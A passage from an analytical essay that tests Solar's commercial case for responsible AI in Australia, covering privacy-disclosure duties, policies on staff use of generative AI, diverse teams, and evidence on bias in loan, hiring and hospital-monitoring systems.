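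These duties fall on AI developers, not on a retailer that buys a chatbot. A much broader duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). The duty applies even if a human reviews the output.

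That is three years and nine months after Solar's article. A firm that already keeps a list of its AI systems will find the new duty easy to meet, and in the 2025 Index only 32% kept structured records of their AI use. But the head start saves only a few weeks of staff time, a much smaller effect than the disrupted supply chains that Solar described. Careless firms would lose their place in supply chains only if their business customers demanded proof of good practice. The low rate of vendor checks suggests that most customers were not doing so in 2025, though the 2027 legislation may change that.

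A binding law that made Firm B spend the same A$10,000 as Firm A would remove Firm A's disadvantage, but it would not put Firm A ahead. Responsible firms have good reason to support such a law, because it would stop careless rivals from undercutting them.

### Trust as a national advantage

CSIRO still makes Solar's claim that Australia is well placed to lead. In an article by CSIRO (2025), the researcher Ming Ding says that responsible design produces systems people can trust, that this trust "has real value in the market", and that Australia's competitive advantage in AI lies there. This is true only if foreign customers or investors prefer Australian AI because it is more trustworthy. The Responsible AI Index cannot show that Australian AI is more trustworthy, because it covers only organisations based in Australia. Their average score did not improve between 2024 and 2025.

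Solar proposed that Australia lead by sharing good practice, responding quickly to new rules and aligning with global markets. These are sensible steps, but other countries can take them too. Following international standards is valuable because it lets Australian firms sell abroad on the same terms as everyone else, but it doesn't set them apart.

Australians trust AI so little that public opinion is also an odd basis for the claim. Sceptical customers might push local firms to build safer products that then sell well elsewhere, but only if customers can tell which products are safer. In July 2026, the Australian Government and Albanese both treated trust as something Australia still had to build. The government, announcing its consumer safety priorities, said Australians "must have confidence" in the safety of AI for the country to realise its full benefits. Albanese described his planned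 standards as a way of "building Australians' confidence and trust in AI", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

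## Two practices Solar recommended: generative AI policies and diverse teams

Solar made a specific commercial case for two of the practices she recommended. She told firms to write a policy on how staff may use generative AI, and to have diverse teams design and build their AI systems.

### ChatGPT and hidden use

Solar told the Royal Society of New South Wales in November 2023 that AI had been around since the 1950s, and that the real change ChatGPT brought was "the ease with which every single person can engage" with AI.

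Easy access to generative AI creates a problem for employers, who may not know that their staff are using it. Most staff used to get new software through an IT department, which had to buy and install it, but anyone with a web browser can now ask ChatGPT to draft an email. Solar said that 30% to 40% of employees were using generative AI at work and that 68% "are not telling anyone about it".

Solar saw good news in staff using AI unprompted, because they have probably found a quicker way to work. But a leader who doesn't know about it can't tell what information staff are sharing, or with which services, and she ranked this hidden use among the highest risks for any organisation. She therefore said that the first thing firms "must implement" was a generative AI policy, whatever their leaders thought of the technology.

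Solar attributed the figures only to "our signals", but they probably come from two surveys. Deloitte's *Generation AI* (2023) surveyed 2,000 Australian employees in May 2023. Of these, 32% used generative AI for work, and nearly two-thirds of those users believed their manager did not know. The 68% matches a survey by Fishbowl, a networking app for professionals. According to Tech.co's *68% of ChatGPT Users Admit Hiding It From Their Boss*, 43% of the 11,793 respondents used AI tools at work, and 68% of those users had not told their boss. Fishbowl is based in San Francisco, and SHRM's *AI in Workplace Is Like the Wild West* (2023) mentions Amazon staff among the respondents.

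Solar may therefore have applied a largely foreign figure to Australian workplaces. This makes little difference to the size of the problem, since Deloitte's Australian figure is close to 68%. Her wording matters more, because "not telling anyone" overstates the secrecy. An employee whose boss doesn't know may have told colleagues, or may never have been asked.

In a firm of 100 people, Deloitte's figures would mean about 32 users, 21 of them without their manager's knowledge. Two years later, Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, gave a similar estimate, that between 21% and 27% of workers were hiding their use, according to The Week's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025). The agency took that range from several studies, and some may be old, since 21% matches the share calculated from Deloitte's 2023 answers. We therefore can't tell from the range whether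 hidden use has grown.

Open and hidden use combined has probably grown. The professional services firm EY (2025) found in August 2025 that 68% of Australian workers were using AI. The Australian National University, in partnership with Google, surveyed more than 3,500 adults. Its *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) reported that 48.6% had tried generative AI at least once. This figure is lower than EY's partly because it includes people without jobs and counts only generative AI.

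### What a policy can change

In EY's survey, 72% of workers worried about breaching data or regulatory rules when they used AI, and only 35% had received any formal training from their employer. One in four said their employer did not permit AI tools. A policy that names the approved tools and the data staff must keep out of them would settle many of these worries.

A generative AI policy would do less about the reasons people give for hiding their use. The Week reports that workers feel using AI is cheating and fear that others will see them as lazy. A written rule allowing AI can't stop a manager from thinking less of someone who uses it. The Irish Times' *Bosses struggle to police workers' use of AI* (2024) reports that almost half of desk workers in a 2024 survey by the messaging company Slack, which was not specific to Australia, said they would be uncomfortable telling their managers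 they used AI. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, told the newspaper that secret users "look like geniuses" and want to keep it that way. Someone who uses AI to finish a day's work in an hour also has little reason to say so if they would be given more work.

The Week argues that clearer rules could reduce hidden use. That is plausible, but it is inferred from what workers say rather than from a measured change in behaviour. A proper test would track hidden use in similar firms before and after some of them adopted a policy. Simply comparing firms with and without policies would introduce a selection effect, because firms that write policies probably also train their staff.

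A policy that allows AI could even increase the number of hidden users. Suppose the firm of 100 adopts one, the number of users doubles from 32 to 64, and half of the users tell their manager. The hidden share falls from two-thirds to a half, but the number of hidden users rises from 21 to 32. The firm may still be safer if those 32 now use an approved service. A ban could have the opposite effect, with fewer people using AI but nearly all of them hiding it.

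Official advice now goes further than Solar's first step. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* warns employers that some staff are probably using AI without their knowledge "whether you have an approved policy or not". It recommends training alongside policies, and says people need to feel safe to disclose how they use AI. Solar wanted the same openness, and said organisations would rather know about a use that didn't fit their strategy than have it hidden.

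Solar's other suggestion, to use generative AI tools that work on an organisation's own controlled data, may do more to prevent leaks. Most people had met generative AI through consumer products trained on "very broad, uncontrolled data sets", and she saw more opportunity in these internal tools. An employee who asks one about parental leave can get an answer from the firm's current leave policy instead of a guess based on the internet. Staff also get an approved place to put confidential documents. But they will keep using ChatGPT if the firm's tool is much worse. The firm also has to organise its files first and decide who may see which of them, and all this is a lot to ask of a business with ten employees.

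A generative AI policy makes commercial sense because it costs little to write and could help prevent an expensive leak of client data. But it gives a firm no lasting advantage, because a rival can write its own within a week.

### The argument for diverse teams

Solar recommended diverse teams partly because models pick up gaps and old prejudices from past data. She believed that people with varied backgrounds would notice more of these problems in time to fix them, before they harmed the public or embarrassed the firm. On BusinessThink's podcast, she said that diversity was right in itself, since everyone should have opportunities, but also "a fundamental business strategy to intercept biases and stay out of the headlines".

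The starting point is well established, but the claim that a diverse team will notice more is weaker. Some gaps are obvious to anyone in the missing group, while others appear only in error rates calculated for thousands of people. The person who spots a problem also needs enough standing to get it fixed.

Walsh agreed about diversity but warned that diverse teams are hard to assemble. He said that only about one in five people in the field are women, so a firm has to make the effort at the start of a project.

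Solar supported her wider case about bias with three examples: a loan model, a recruitment chatbot and a hospital monitoring system.

### The loan model

EY had a model that helped banks decide on loans. Solar told the Royal Society that EY had used a toolkit called Fairlearn to check it, found "a 7% disadvantage that women had", and cut that to 0.3%. Fairlearn is free software that compares a model's results for different groups and can retrain the model to narrow the gaps. Microsoft started Fairlearn, and Solar was working at Microsoft when the accounts of EY's work with it were published.

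Those accounts disagree. Microsoft announced in 2020 that EY had tested Fairlearn on a model trained on mortgage decisions, and reported a large gap between men and women in positive loan decisions. That September, Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020), from Microsoft and EY, published a technical paper, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*. They analysed more than 300,000 loan applications, which may not be the same data. The closest match to Solar's numbers is a Microsoft blog post by Minsoo and Sameki (2021), *Model understanding with Azure Machine Learning*, which gives a gap in accuracy.

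| Account | Gap between men and women | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Positive loan decisions | 15.3 points | 0.43 points |
| Dudík and colleagues | Wrongful rejection of people who would have repaid | 8 points | 1 point |
| Minsoo and Sameki | Accuracy of the model | 7% | under 0.5% |
| Solar | Women's disadvantage in loan approval | 7% | 0.3% |

A model can be less accurate for women because it approves too many of them, so lower accuracy does not always put a group at a disadvantage. Minsoo and Sameki do not say which sex EY's model disadvantaged.

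In the technical paper, the model disadvantaged men. It wrongly rejected 35% of the men who would have repaid their loans, compared with 27% of such women. After Dudík and colleagues retrained it, the rates were 33% for men and 32% for women. The gap narrowed mainly because the model rejected more creditworthy women. It also approved fewer women who would go on to default, which the paper counts as a benefit to them because a default damages a person's credit record. Even so, few people who hear Solar's version would expect the fairer model to reject more women who could repay.

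The example supports her business case in one respect. Dudík and colleagues assumed that a bad loan costs the lender 11.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. Under that assumption, the fairer model cost the lender no more than the original, within the margin of error. They also warn that no toolkit can "solve" fairness. One of their two methods sets a separate cut-off for each sex, which US lending law forbids. The other uses sex only in training, and lawyers are still debating whether that is allowed.

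This example doesn't test whether diverse teams help, because any team could have run the same software. But Fairlearn compares only the groups its users choose, so if nobody on the team thinks to check how a model treats people with disabilities, the results won't show it. A more varied team might choose better comparisons, which is probably the best argument for diversity from this example.

### Why deleting gender does not work

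Walsh explained on the podcast why removing gender from the data doesn't solve the problem. He imagined a company that trains a system to read job applications with gender left out. If more girls than boys play hockey, the system can treat hockey as a sign that the applicant is a woman, and so repeat the company's old preference for men. In his example, the company spends years and millions of dollars on the system before throwing it away.

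The loan study supports his point, because its model treated men and women differently even though sex was never an input. *AI Bias*, from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, reports that banning gender data from machine learning in lending can make outcomes worse for women. A firm also can't check whether its model is fair to women unless it records gender, and holding such sensitive data conflicts somewhat with the advice to collect as little personal information as possible.

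### The recruitment chatbot

Solar's second example was Sapia.ai, an Australian company whose chatbot conducts early job interviews. She told the Royal Society that 37% more women applied when they knew AI would assess them, and attributed the figure to a study with "a university in the UK". A month earlier she had told Foyster that women were 30% more likely to apply.

The study is almost certainly *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024), an earlier version of which had circulated since 2023. The researchers work at Monash University in Melbourne and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, not in the UK. They advertised a real web designer job and told some randomly chosen applicants that AI would assess them, and the others that a hiring team would.

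Telling applicants about the AI closed 36% of the gap between men's and women's rates of completing the application. Sapia.ai's *Abstract* of the study reports this as "a 36% increase in the amount of women applying", which is a very different claim, and Solar's 37% is probably a misquotation of it. For example, if 70% of men and 50% of women normally finish the application, the gap is 20 points. If women's rate then rises to 53.6% and men's falls to 66.4%, the gap closes by 36%, but only 7% more women apply. Avery and colleagues found that part of the change came from men dropping out.

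Solar's 30% probably comes from the paper's statement that women's completion rose by about 30 percentage points relative to men's. That is hard to reconcile with the other result, a 36% reduction in the gap, because the gap would have had to start at about 83 points.

A second experiment in the same paper gives her better support. Avery and colleagues asked people who work in technology to score the applications. Assessors who could see names scored women substantially lower than men, but the difference disappeared when they also saw the AI's scores. Across both experiments combined, adding AI raised the proportion of women among the top tenth of applicants by 160%. Three of the same researchers have since run another hiring experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), in which human recruiters showed several cognitive biases that the AI did not.

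But hiding the names also removed the difference in scores, and a firm can do that without buying AI. The results also provide no information about who built the chatbot. The first experiment measured how applicants reacted to a sentence about AI, and the researchers' surveys suggest that women reacted well partly because they expected human assessors to be biased.

### The hospital's community board

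HIVE, the monitoring system at Royal Perth Hospital, comes closest to testing the argument, because it involves people outside the technical team. Four medical staff watch over 200 patients remotely, about 50 each, and depend on the system to show who needs help. The community board that meets when the data drift can ask about things the engineers may have missed.

Solar described how the board works but gave no example of a decision that it changed, or of patients who got better care as a result. The trigger would also miss a system that had served one group of patients badly since its first day, because steady data would never prompt a meeting. The board could catch this by asking for regular checks of results for each group.

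### Who builds the model, and on what data

The most direct evidence on Solar's claim comes from an experiment she did not mention. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each build a model to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' working conditions, including the quality of the training data, the incentives, and reminders about bias.

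Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups built less biased models than other engineers, and engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias did no better. This counts against the idea that a firm can fix its models by hiring people who will personally spot the unfairness.

Another result from the same experiment supported Solar. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. The benefit came from combining the groups' predictions rather than from any one person's background, which is close to what she meant by having more eyes on the risks.

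These engineers worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. In a real team, people talk and defer to whoever is senior, so a firm could hire a varied group and still end up with one person's blind spots. A firm that wants the benefit should have people test the model separately before they meet to discuss the results. Before that, it should spend on better data, which made the largest difference to bias in the experiment.
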